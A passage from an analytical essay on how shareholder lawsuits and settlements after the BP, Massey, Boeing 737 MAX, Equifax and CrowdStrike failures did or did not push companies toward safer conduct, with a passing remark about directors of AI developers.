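The federal appeals court for Texas, the Fifth Circuit, upheld the decision. Higginbotham explained the ruling with an example in which the true chance of a major spill was 2%, but BP's statements implied 0.5%. A pension fund barred from taking risks above 1% would not have bought the shares if it had known the true risk. A bolder fund would still have bought them, at a slightly lower price. Both funds lose the same amount when the spill comes, but only the pension fund can say that the lie exposed it to the spill. Paying the bolder fund for its whole loss would insure it against a risk it was willing to run.

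If a spill takes $20 off the share price, the bolder fund overpaid by about 30 cents a share, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier price-inflation example. Under the investors' method, it would have recovered most of the $20. The method provided no way to distinguish the two funds, so a court would have had to examine each investor separately to find out who would have refused to buy.

The investors could not use the fraud-on-the-market presumption to show what caused their loss, because it covers only reliance. Higginbotham added that their theory might even defeat the presumption, which assumes that people buy on price, because these investors said they had cared about the risk itself. They asked to try again with a different measure of damages, but the trial judge refused them a third attempt and the appeals court upheld his decision.

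Reiser and Toll point out that investors could still sue individually if they could show that they would not have bought BP's shares had they known how limited the management system was. This is realistic for a large pension fund, but someone with a few hundred shares probably lost their claim when they lost the class action.

The later buyers had an easier case. They argued that the price would have fallen sooner if BP had been honest about the flow of oil, and their expert measured how much the price had been inflated by how far it fell on six days when bad news came out. Some of that news had little to do with the flow rate. On one of those days, BP's board was discussing alternatives to paying its dividend. The trial judge found it "difficult to imagine" how cancelling a dividend corrected a statement about leaking oil. He certified the class anyway, because investors did not have to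 prove at that stage that the misstatements had caused their losses. The appeals court agreed, and added that the expert could remove any day that later turned out not to count.

The class action therefore went ahead only on statements about a disaster already in progress. Investors could compare BP's public figure for the spill with its internal ones, whereas nobody can measure the chance of a blowout so directly. Fear of this kind of suit gives a company a good reason to describe a spill honestly but a weaker reason to drill more safely, because the suit did not cover anything BP had said about drilling.

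### Under 1% of BP's bill

BP agreed in 2016 to pay $175 million to settle with the later buyers, according to BP's *Deepwater Horizon* (2016). The class covered people who bought its American shares between April 26 and May 28, 2010, according to a notice ordered by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2016). JURIST's *BP to pay shareholders $175 million in class action settlement* (2016) reports that BP had won approval earlier that year for a $20 billion settlement with the Department of Justice, for Clean Water Act penalties and damage to natural resources.

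The shareholders' $175 million is about 0.9% of the two settlements combined. BP agreed to pay about $4,000 per barrel spilled in the government settlement and $35 per barrel in the class settlement. The $20 billion government settlement does not include BP's own clean-up spending or its payments to injured people and businesses. If those added another $20 billion, the shareholders' part would fall to about 0.4%. However, the class settlement left other securities suits over the spill unresolved, so investors may have recovered more.

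### Massey's earlier safety settlement

In 2006 a fire at Massey's Aracoma mine killed two miners. The following year the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust, a shareholder, brought a derivative suit alleging that the directors had failed to make sure employees obeyed safety and environmental laws. The suit settled in 2008 in exchange for five years of reforms. These were meant to get safety information from the mines to the board and on to shareholders, according to the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust v. Don L. Blankenship* (2013). The board had to create a safety committee to report every quarter on whether Massey was complying with mine safety law.

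In principle, a safety-minded shareholder would want this from an oversight claim. But federal safety citations against Massey had risen every year since 2005 and reached a record 10,653 in 2009, according to *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Judge Strine, 2011). That year, inspectors issued 48 orders withdrawing miners from Upper Big Branch over repeated serious violations, nearly 19 times the national rate.

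Massey's directors responded that inspectors had become stricter with the whole industry, and that Massey's violations per inspection day had gone from slightly above the industry average in 2008 to slightly below it in 2009. The total number of citations may therefore exaggerate how much the mines had deteriorated. Stricter inspection across the industry does less to explain the withdrawal orders, which were much more frequent at Upper Big Branch than elsewhere.

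The precautions that failed at Massey's mine were ordinary. A state-commissioned investigation blamed poor ventilation, badly maintained water sprays and too little rock dust, the crushed limestone that miners spread to keep coal dust from igniting. The investigators thought a mine of that size could justify a full-time, two-man rock-dusting crew on at least two shifts a day. Massey had a single two-man crew, which did the job part-time with faulty equipment. After the explosion, 79% of 1,803 dust samples failed the federal standard. Massey could have dusted the mine properly by paying a few more salaries and buying some working machinery, but it had not done so despite two years of reports to a board committee.

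The likely reason is that the settlement changed what the board was told but left the same chief executive, Don Blankenship, running the mines. He made large and small decisions about individual mines himself and fought openly with the federal regulator. In 2005 he had told mine superintendents to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything other than "run coal". He later said people had misunderstood him, but Strine thought employees could reasonably conclude that profits came before safety. After 2008 the board took some steps to improve compliance, but none were directed at Blankenship or his senior managers.

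### The class settlement after the explosion

Massey's investors also brought a securities class action. They alleged that the company had repaired its reputation after the 2006 deaths by stressing its commitment to safety in its SEC filings, according to the law firm Robbins Geller. The two sides agreed on a $265 million cash settlement in December 2013, Coal Age reported. That same month, the Texas judge first refused to certify a class of BP investors. Massey's investors recovered money over statements about safety made before an accident, which BP's earlier buyers could not do as a class.

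Massey's shareholders also had help from the criminal case. According to Lipkin (2014), in *How They Won It*, their lawyers reached a deal with federal prosecutors that let them obtain evidence, which gave them the leverage to settle. The law-firm site SEC Whistleblower Advocate puts the fall in Massey's market value at more than $3 billion, and the settlement came to less than 9% of that.

By then Massey belonged to Alpha Natural Resources, a rival coal company that had bought it in 2011. Alpha had also agreed to make $209 million in payments and safety investments to resolve the criminal investigation, according to the Department of Justice.

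| | BP | Massey |
|---|---|---|
| Class settlement | $175 million | $265 million |
| Main federal settlement | $20 billion | $209 million |
| Class settlement as a share of the two | 0.9% | 56% |

The 56% figure overstates how much the suit mattered because it omits lost production and the wrongful-death settlements with miners' families beyond the $46.5 million in restitution included in the federal agreement. An expert for the shareholders estimated the disaster's total cost to Massey at $900 million to $1.4 billion. The class settlement equals 19% to 29% of that, which is still a large addition to the cost of an accident.

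Alpha, which had not run the mine before the explosion, inherited the liability. Massey's former shareholders received 46% of the combined company in the merger. If they kept those shares and Alpha paid the full settlement itself, they bore about $122 million of the compensation meant for Massey shareholders.

### What the sale did to the claims against directors

Within weeks of the explosion, shareholders also filed derivative suits. They eventually sued fourteen former directors and officers, including Blankenship and the chief compliance officer, Jeffrey Jarosinski, accusing them of knowingly disregarding mine safety law. Courts usually dismiss oversight claims early, but Strine had little doubt that this one would survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. He also thought that, at that stage, directors of a company with Massey's record could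 not rely on the appearance of a compliance effort if they knew serious violations were continuing.

The sale to Alpha ended the shareholders' case. Under Delaware law a derivative claim is the company's property, so it passes to whoever buys the company. A shareholder can pursue the claim only while still owning the shares. The only exceptions are for a merger that is just a reorganisation, or one that is a fraud carried out solely to get rid of the suit.

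Massey's shareholders asked Strine to block the merger because the board had not put the claims into a trust for their benefit. They suggested that the claims were worth more than $1 billion. Strine replied that their expert had estimated the disaster's full cost to Massey, which was far more than anyone was likely to recover from its directors and officers. The company's charter protected directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the shareholders would have to prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. If they proved this, insurers might refuse to pay, and even the wealthy directors might not have enough money to cover the damages. The same proof could also expose the company to punitive damages in other cases. Strine criticised the board for never valuing the claims, but he did not think the directors had sold Massey to escape them.

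More than 99% of the votes cast by Massey's shareholders favoured the merger with Alpha. When the board approved it, the offer was worth 27% more than the share price just before the explosion. A request from prosecutors and then Alpha's bankruptcy delayed the derivative case for more than five years. The Delaware Court of Chancery found in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017) that the oversight claim would have been viable, but dismissed it because the shareholders no longer owned Massey shares. Alpha remained free to bring the claim itself.

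The sale also ended the 2008 safety reforms, which had two years left to run. Alpha amended Massey's charter to apply Alpha's own safety programmes, and Massey's new sole director decided that several of the old policies conflicted with the amendment. Eleven days after the explosion, the Manville trust had asked a West Virginia court to hold Massey's directors in contempt. The trust said that the company's 2009 disclosures lacked a required safety report, and that this suggested wider breaches of the settlement. The courts never ruled on these claims, because the West Virginia court held that the former shareholders could no longer enforce the settlement. Justice Davis (2013), dissenting, called the result "patently unfair".

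A disaster can therefore weaken the legal claims it creates, because the lower share price attracts buyers and a sale takes the claims away from the shareholders most eager to pursue them. A sale is less likely to protect directors of the largest AI developers, since few buyers could afford those companies.

### What changed in operations, and who caused it

The court opinions contain no injury or spill rates for the years after the accidents. Falling rates would be weak evidence that the lawsuits improved safety, because a year in which 29 people die at one mine is very likely to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes. Any improvement could also have come from Massey's new owner and the criminal investigation it faced, or from BP's $20 billion government settlement. Studies that compare injuries at many firms, only some of which became harder to sue, can better isolate the effect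 of the suits. For BP and Massey, the best available evidence is who asked for each change.

The clearest link to a shareholder suit is a committee that Massey's board set up in August 2010 in response to the derivative claims. Its two new independent directors were to advise on the claims and on changes to Massey's operations. In November they told the other independent directors that safety procedures across the company's mines were suboptimal and that it needed new leadership. Don Blankenship, the chief executive, resigned the next month with about $12 million in severance. The committee may have hastened his departure, but a senior director had been discussing retirement with him since the summer, before the committee existed. The board was also unhappy with his public attacks on the regulator and his resistance to selling the company.

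The committee proposed a panel of outside safety experts too. The board shelved the idea, apparently because it might put off buyers.

Prosecutors won more for mine safety than shareholders did. In return for not being prosecuted, Alpha agreed to spend at least $80 million on health and safety at the former Massey mines and to put $48 million into a trust for research on miners' health and safety. The $265 million class settlement paid cash to investors, who had no reason to bargain for better ventilation in mines that another company now owned. At BP, the management system at the centre of the suit had come from the Baker Panel's recommendations, years before the spill.

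Shareholders cannot be credited with every change that prosecutors didn't demand, because the two pressures were not independent. Prosecutors strengthened the class action by letting investors obtain evidence and weakened the derivative suit by delaying it. The pressures also overlapped before the explosion. In 2008, the year of its derivative settlement, Massey pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the Aracoma fire and agreed to pay $20 million over water pollution. Even if its mines had clearly become safer afterwards, nobody could have said which of these was responsible. Together they did not make Upper Big Branch safe enough, although conditions there might have been even worse without them.

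The settlements do allow a rough estimate of how much the threat of a class action could add to safety spending. The invented company in the earlier model spends about $230 million a year on safety to avoid a $10 billion disaster. If a shareholder settlement added 0.9% to its losses, as at BP, the company would spend less than $1 million more each year. If the settlement added 19% to 29%, as at Massey, the company would spend roughly $17 million to $26 million more. These estimates are on the high side because they assume that managers are certain a disaster would lead to such a settlement and that no insurer would pay any of it.

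Deterrence also depends on managers estimating the chance of a disaster correctly. Strine doubted that Blankenship would knowingly have risked destroying Upper Big Branch, because Massey planned to ship about 1.6 million tons of coal from it during the rest of 2010. The mine was worth far more to Massey than the cost of a properly staffed rock-dusting crew. If Blankenship neglected rock-dusting because he thought a major explosion was impossible, a larger shareholder settlement would hardly have changed his mind. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards.

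## Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing, like Massey, settled a shareholder suit over safety by changing the safety information its board received, and then had another serious accident within two years. The suit followed two 737 MAX crashes that together killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019.

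Both aircraft crashed because of flight-control software called MCAS. The position of the 737 MAX's engines tended to push its nose up, so Boeing added MCAS to push it down. The software relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS forced the aircraft down. Boeing had not properly explained the software to pilots or to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Three days after the second crash, the FAA grounded the fleet for 20 months. In 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022).

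In a securities class action in Illinois, shareholders claim that Boeing misled them about the aircraft's safety after the first crash. That case is still going on. In a derivative suit in Delaware, pension funds that held Boeing shares claimed on the company's behalf that its directors had failed to monitor safety. That suit settled in 2021.

### Why oversight claims usually fail

Oversight claims are also called *Caremark* claims, after a 1996 Delaware decision. The hard part is proving bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors who tried but did the job badly are not liable on such a claim, even if they were grossly negligent. Delaware judges have repeatedly called this the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

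Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle, because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to bring it. They can bypass the board only by giving specific reasons why a majority of directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually that those directors would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders therefore need strong evidence at the start of the case.

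*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier to bring such a claim over safety. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for the company, as Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* explains. After the ruling, a judge could infer bad faith if a company had no system for informing the board about safety, so shareholders did not need to find out what each director had been thinking.

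Boeing's board also had no committee specifically responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, according to *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, StudyBuddy Pro's student summary of the Delaware ruling.

The shareholders could show this because Delaware law lets them inspect some company records before they sue. The first two shareholders to ask received 81 and 389 documents from Boeing. A union fund went to court for more and got over 41,000, including internal emails and papers that Boeing had withheld from others as privileged. The lead plaintiffs, New York State's pension fund and a Colorado fund for firefighters and police officers, eventually had about 44,100. Investors in a securities class action have no access to discovery at that stage.

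In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claim against Boeing's directors proceed but dismissed the claims against its officers. She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and ignored red flags after it (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021). She wrote that the passengers and their families were the main victims, but that the law also recognised "another set of victims: Boeing as an enterprise, and its stockholders" (quoted in Fortune, 2021).

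Zurn had not found anyone liable, and the shareholders' lead lawyer, Joel Friedlander, thought the half of the case covering the period before Lion Air was weak, because he would have had to prove that better oversight would have caught the defect before Boeing built and sold the fleet. He thought it would be easier to show that the board should have acted between the crashes. But even if the board had grounded the aircraft immediately after the first crash, Boeing would still have had to pay an enormous amount to fix it. The directors' failure to act would therefore account only for the second crash and the longer grounding, which cost far less than $20 billion.

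### A settlement paid to Boeing

Twenty-nine days after Zurn's ruling, the two sides agreed to settle. The amount was $237.5 million, according to Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action* (2021). The directors' insurers paid it to Boeing, which kept about $219 million after $18.26 million in lawyers' fees. Some accounts put the settlement at about $225 million, a figure that Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit* attributed to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

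The derivative settlement was the largest recovery on an oversight claim in Delaware, but it covered only about 1% of Boeing's losses. It was also small next to what the victims' families could claim. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of one of the 157 people who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Nine awards of that size would exceed the settlement.

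In the earlier model, shareholder suits add to the cost of a disaster, but this one reduced Boeing's costs by $219 million, ignoring any later rise in its insurance premiums. Such a suit can deter accidents only if it worries the directors, and Boeing's directors paid nothing.

Walter Ryan, who owned $6 million of Boeing shares, objected to the settlement partly for this reason. His lawyer pointed out that Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, had left with $62 million, and argued that even a contribution of about $1 million from him would have helped deter another failure. Friedlander replied that the defendants would not have agreed to a settlement that required personal payments on top of the insurance. Waiting was also risky, because $280 million of the $550 million in insurance also covered Boeing itself, and a settlement of the class action could have used up much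 of the money.

Zurn approved the settlement. She noted that nobody had found the directors liable, and that a trial might have produced a larger award but could not have produced governance reforms. The settlement also spared the directors from testifying under oath about what they had known.

### What Boeing agreed to change

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Directors | Add a director with expertise in aerospace, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three such directors |
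| Chair | Separate the posts of chair and chief executive in the bylaws |
| Aerospace Safety Committee | Appoint only independent directors, with relevant expertise where possible |
| Reports to that committee | Report at least twice a year, covering employees' safety complaints, FAA directives and significant communications with the FAA |
| Reports to the full board | Have the chief aerospace safety officer report at least twice a year |
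| Ombudsperson | Create a neutral, confidential channel for engineers who do certification work on the FAA's behalf |
| Executive pay | Continue to consider safety when setting it |
| Disclosure | Publish the safety improvements made since the crashes |

Boeing had to keep the ombudsperson for five years and the other measures for at least four. If those periods began when the court approved the settlement in early 2022, most of the requirements ended in early 2026 and the ombudsperson requirement will end in early 2027. Boeing can keep any of the measures voluntarily.

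Several of these measures predated the settlement. Boeing adopted a plan for a board committee on aerospace safety in September 2019, according to the appeals court opinion in FindLaw's *State of Rhode Island Office of the General Treasurer v. Boeing Company*. Shareholders filed the first derivative suit the next month, although they had been demanding records since April. Boeing also separated the posts of chair and chief executive in October 2019, according to its 2021 proxy statement. The settlement mainly made these measures harder for Boeing to reverse.

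The ombudsperson was the clearest addition. The FAA leaves much of its certification work to engineers Boeing employs, who might be afraid to challenge the company. Under the settlement terms quoted by Ombuds Blog (2021), the ombudsperson could take these engineers' concerns directly to the safety committee if managers were not addressing them.

Almost all the measures concerned who heard about safety problems and who sat on the board. None required Boeing to hire inspectors, slow its production lines or spend a particular amount on preventing defects.

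### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The Alaska Airlines crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the plug's four bolts were missing, as *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) recounts.

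The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. Boeing moved it down the assembly line anyway and made the repair 19 days later. Workers took out the bolts to open the door plug, replaced the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the finished work.

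The NTSB saw this as a symptom of "systemic nonconformance issues", and an FAA audit found 97 alleged breaches of the agency's requirements. Boeing had told investors that it was eliminating "traveled work", the practice of moving unfinished aircraft down the production line. According to the investors who later sued, a whistleblower said that the practice had continued after the crashes, and others described retaliation against employees who reported problems.

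The settlement's four-year term had more than two years left. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the board discussed safety at every meeting. Managers told directors about the inexperienced workforce and Spirit's defects. They also reported that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that efforts to stop this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. The directors had been told about much of what was wrong in the factories, so the main weakness was probably in fixing it.

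Boeing's directors may never have learned that the FAA had taken numerous actions since 2019 over the company's policy on removals, the procedure that workers failed to follow with the door plug. The board's papers mentioned FAA investigations, but the shareholders could not show that directors knew what those investigations were about. The settlement had required managers to report significant communications with the FAA, which would seem to cover these actions.

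The ombudsperson programme was also badly placed to catch the mistake. Shareholders had negotiated it in response to the 2018 and 2019 crashes, which involved a faulty design and poor communication with the regulator, so it served engineers who certified aircraft for the FAA. Mechanics in a different part of the company made the 2024 mistake.

One blowout cannot establish whether the reforms made Boeing's aircraft safer. We cannot observe the accidents they may have prevented, and the pandemic, which led Boeing to lay off and rehire many workers, would have raised the risk anyway. We also cannot tell from the blowout whether directors of other companies became more careful after reading about the settlement. The blowout is stronger evidence that Boeing's problem was not a lack of financial incentive. The crashes had cost more than $22.5 billion, and Boeing could still face prosecution if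 it broke the promises it made in a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice. If these did not ensure that someone recorded the removal of four bolts, a shareholder suit that added another 1% to the cost probably would not have either.

Regulators could intervene directly in production. Within hours of the accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft, and later that month it limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month until it was satisfied with Boeing's corrections. In June 2024, Boeing agreed to buy Spirit, partly to improve quality.

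The criminal case had less effect. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, but a judge rejected the guilty plea that followed. A new agreement in 2025 required Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the families of those killed in the crashes. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that a judge then dismissed the case at the government's request, despite disagreeing with it.

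More than a dozen lawsuits over the door plug were pending in Washington state in August 2026, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*. In October, Boeing avoided punitive damages in the first civil case, the aviation site aero.de reported in *Boeing muss keinen "Strafschadensersatz" leisten* (2026).

### The second oversight suit

Pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma brought a new oversight claim over the blowout, and the same judge, Zurn, dismissed it in August 2026. The funds had filled 95 pages with reports the board had received over three years and argued that nearly every one was a red flag.

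Zurn disagreed, writing that the reports were at most "yellow flags". Many dealt with business risks, such as a shortage of experienced workers, which Delaware law leaves to directors' judgment. Others concerned legal compliance but did not show that the board needed to step in, because managers were already working on the problem. Still others, such as reports of debris left inside aircraft, were unrelated to the missing bolts.

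The funds also compared Boeing to Massey, arguing that Boeing's directors had approved production targets that the company could not meet safely or legally. Zurn rejected the comparison because the funds did not claim that the targets broke any law, and Boeing had repeatedly delayed production increases when problems arose. A separate derivative case in Virginia, over what Boeing told investors about its safety oversight, survived a motion to dismiss in December 2024.

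The reforms that shareholders won in 2022 helped to defeat their second claim. In 2021 the directors were vulnerable because the board did not regularly receive safety information. By 2024 it received so much that Zurn described it as "attentive to safety". In the earlier model, this additional reporting reduces *q*, the chance that a suit succeeds, whether or not it reduces *p*, the chance of an accident.

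The rule is partly sensible, because directors would have a reason not to ask for reports if every worrying one could be used against them. But once a board has a working reporting system, the threat of an oversight claim gives it little further reason to make sure that managers fix the problems reported. The board may not even have much reason to ask for detail. The directors were safer from liability because the papers that mentioned FAA investigations did not say what the investigations were about.

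### Class actions over both accidents

The Illinois class action covers investors who bought between November 7, 2018, just after the Lion Air crash, and October 18, 2019. As in the BP case, the class includes only people who bought after the first disaster. But if Boeing had told the public after Lion Air how dangerous MCAS was, airlines and regulators would probably have grounded the aircraft before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Penalizing false reassurance between two accidents is therefore much closer to penalizing unsafe conduct than penalizing the understatement of an oil leak is.

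The penalty has been slow to arrive. A judge certified the class on March 16, 2026, seven years after the second crash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit* (2026). In May the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, allowed Boeing to appeal that decision immediately (Konnath, *Boeing Can Appeal Class Cert. In 737 Max Investor Suit*, 2026). The SEC had obtained $200 million from Boeing over similar allegations long before either ruling.

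A group of large funds is suing separately in Illinois over 341 statements about the crashes and their aftermath. In March 2026 the judge dismissed most of the case but let part of it continue, according to A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action* (2026).

Boeing's shares fell 8% on the first trading day after the door plug blew out, and investors also brought a class action in Virginia. They challenged 40 statements made over three years. Some were vague, such as "Safety dominates Boeing", but the promise to eliminate traveled work was specific enough to check. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case and certified a class in March 2025. On July 20, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, reversed the certification because the investors had no adequate method of calculating damages. BP's earlier buyers had failed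 for the same reason.

The investors' expert proposed to base damages on price inflation, as usual, but he did not settle on whether to measure it as a fixed number of dollars throughout the three years, a fixed percentage of the share price, or an amount that changed as Boeing made new statements. The appeals court called this "a series of 'maybes,' 'perhapses' and 'what ifs'", as Stempel reported for Reuters.

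Boeing argued that, on the investors' own theory, its general assurances had become important only through repetition, so the inflation in its share price must have grown over time. Suppose the inflation was $1 a share in early 2021 and $10 by the end of 2023. Damages fixed at $10 a share would then pay an investor who bought in 2021 and kept the shares ten times what he had overpaid.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Jones Day's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Securities Fraud Case* (2026) emphasises that an expert cannot just offer a "menu of options". Kubota and Leopard (2026) argue in *4th Circ. Boeing Class Cert. Ruling May Have Limited Reach* that the decision depended on very specific circumstances and did not raise the standard for other investors. The case has gone back to the trial court. Even on the narrow reading, damages are harder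 for investors to calculate when a company gives vague reassurances over several years than when it tells a single specific lie.

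## Data breaches and software failures

Equifax, like Boeing, reassured investors in general terms for years before a failure became public, but its investors recovered $149 million in less than three years. Equifax, one of the three largest credit reporting agencies in the world, keeps the Social Security numbers, addresses and payment histories that lenders use to judge borrowers. On September 7, 2017, it announced that hackers had stolen personal data on about 143 million Americans, a count that eventually reached 148 million. By September 15 its shares had fallen almost 36%. Two years later a different lawsuit, not the shareholders' suit, led Equifax to promise to spend at least $1 billion on data security, the kind of effect that defenders of shareholder suits hope for.

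### What Equifax said about its security

The hackers used a flaw in Apache Struts, a free program for building websites. Security firms publicised the flaw in March 2017 and a corrected version was available by March 8, but Equifax did not install it. The hackers got in that month and had access to sensitive data for more than 75 days before anyone at the company noticed.

The precautions that investors said Equifax lacked were ordinary, like the rock dust at Massey's mine. According to the ruling in *In re Equifax Inc. Securities Litigation*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, investors alleged that one employee installed security updates by hand across the whole network, with no way of knowing where the vulnerable software was running. They also alleged that a portal for managing credit disputes had "admin" as both its username and its password, and that Equifax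 left much of its data unencrypted and kept the keys for any encrypted data on the same public-facing servers.

Equifax's website advertised "advanced security, protections and redundancies". The company said it regularly updated its procedures to "meet or exceed established best practices at all times".

Equifax argued that the investors were really complaining about bad management, which the Supreme Court had put outside Rule 10b-5 in 1977. Judge Thomas Thrash accepted that principle but wrote that the investors were suing over false statements about the quality of Equifax's security, not over poor security itself.

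He went through the statements by type in January 2019:

| Subject of the claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of Equifax's security | Survived | Investors alleged specific failings that contradicted the claims |
| Compliance with data protection law and best practice | Survived | Investors alleged that managers had disregarded security throughout the company |
| Warning that systems "could be vulnerable" to a breach | Dismissed | Equifax was not concealing a breach when it gave the warning |
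| Executives' certificates about internal controls | Dismissed | The certificates concerned financial reporting |
| Executives' opinions about security | Mostly dismissed | Only the chief executive allegedly had information that contradicted them |
| Failure to announce the breach earlier | Dismissed | Equifax did not know of it until late July, and the breach alone did not make earlier statements false |

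Equifax also said that phrases such as "committed" to data security were too vague for any investor to rely on. That defence often works, and another judge had recently accepted it from the restaurant chain Chipotle in a case about food safety. Thrash rejected it because Equifax had often repeated the assurances and because keeping data safe was central to its business. He cited an earlier ruling that let Massey's investors sue over the claim that safety was a "first priority every day". Vague promises are therefore riskier when they concern something central to a company's business, though the outcome still depends a good deal on the judge.

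Investors also had to show intent, and on this point their case failed against three of the four executives they had sued. It survived against the chief executive, Richard Smith. In March 2017 he had personally overseen an investigation of the company's defences by the security firm Mandiant, which allegedly found them grossly inadequate. According to the investors, Equifax then blocked a broader review. Two of the other executives had sold more than $1 million of shares within days of Equifax discovering the breach, but Thrash did not think the complaint adequately alleged that they intended to deceive.

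This gives chief executives a reason not to look for weaknesses. Smith was exposed because he had asked an outside firm to look for them, and a chief executive who never asked would have been harder to sue. Equifax itself could not have avoided the suit as easily, because Thrash also counted the knowledge of two technology executives as the company's own, according to BLB&G's *In re Equifax Inc. Securities Litigation*, a case summary by the investors' lawyers. Oversight claims create the opposite incentive, since Boeing's directors were most vulnerable when they received no regular safety reports.

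### Who required the $1 billion

In July 2019 Equifax settled with both regulators and consumers. It agreed to pay up to $425 million to compensate consumers and provide credit monitoring. It also agreed to pay $175 million to 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and $100 million to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Claims Journal's *Equifax Agrees to Pay $700 Million to Settle U.S. Breach Probe* (2019).

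The $1 billion minimum for data security came from the settlement of the consumers' class action, according to Claims Journal and Consumer Finance Monitor (2019). Equifax had to spend the money over five years, an independent assessor would audit its compliance, and the court could enforce the terms, according to Security Magazine. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also required Equifax to test its safeguards and to have an outsider assess its security programme every two years. The FTC could approve or reject the assessor. Equifax's board, or a committee of it, had to certify each year that the company was complying.

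The shareholders signed a cash settlement in February 2020, seven months after Equifax had committed to the spending. Their suit was already pending when the company negotiated with the consumers, so it may have added some pressure. But like Massey's investors, the shareholders had little reason to bargain for better precautions. The consumers had a reason to, because they could not remove their records from a credit bureau and the next breach would expose them again.

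Committing Equifax to five years of security spending addressed a real problem. CIO's *Equifax's billion-dollar data breach disaster* quotes Mary Frantz, a security expert whose declaration accompanied the consumer settlement. She had seen companies in many industries fund security generously after a breach and then "drastically scale back" after a year or two, often before finishing the planned improvements. Frantz supported the deal, so she had reason to stress this, but five years of spending at an average of $200 million a year would outlast the period she describes. Not all of the $1 billion was extra spending, because Equifax would have had to rebuild much of its security anyway. The settlement mainly kept it from cutting back before the work was finished.

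The shareholders' $149 million was a substantial penalty, equal to about 21% of the $700 million that Equifax could owe consumers and governments, compared with 0.9% for BP. Including the company's other costs, such as the security work, would lower that percentage. Equifax could still manage the combined bill. It told investors that it planned to pay its $380.5 million contribution to the consumer fund from existing borrowing facilities.

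### Why a breach or an outage proves little by itself

Equifax relied heavily on an older case won by Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops. Hackers stole 130 million card numbers from Heartland, which had said that it placed "significant emphasis on maintaining a high level of security". In 2009 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the investors' suit because a company can take security seriously and still be hacked, so the attack did not contradict Heartland's statement.

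Thrash agreed with that reasoning but thought Equifax's investors had alleged much more than a breach. They had audits by KPMG, Deloitte and Mandiant, accounts from former employees, and Smith's admission to Congress that the core credit databases were unencrypted. This fits Strauss's finding that investors do better when someone else has already investigated.

Marriott, the hotel group, also won dismissal of a shareholder suit over a data breach. Investors more recently lost a suit against CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects computers against attacks. In July 2024, a fault in that software crashed more than 8 million Windows computers around the world. Shareholders led by New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, claimed that the company had concealed inadequate testing and quality assurance, according to Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over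 Huge Software Outage* (2026).

In January 2026, Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the investors' suit over CrowdStrike's software outage. The investors had adequately alleged that two statements were false or misleading, but they had not raised a strong inference of intent or recklessness, according to A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports that it was not enough to allege that the company's two top executives had created a culture that put speed first to maximise profits.

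The allegation about speed matters most for safety because, if true, it describes the sort of management that a deterrent ought to discourage. But almost every software company wants to release products quickly, and that does not show that an executive knew a particular statement about testing was false. Smith had allegedly received a report that Equifax's systems were inadequate, whereas CrowdStrike's investors presented nothing comparable that satisfied the judge.

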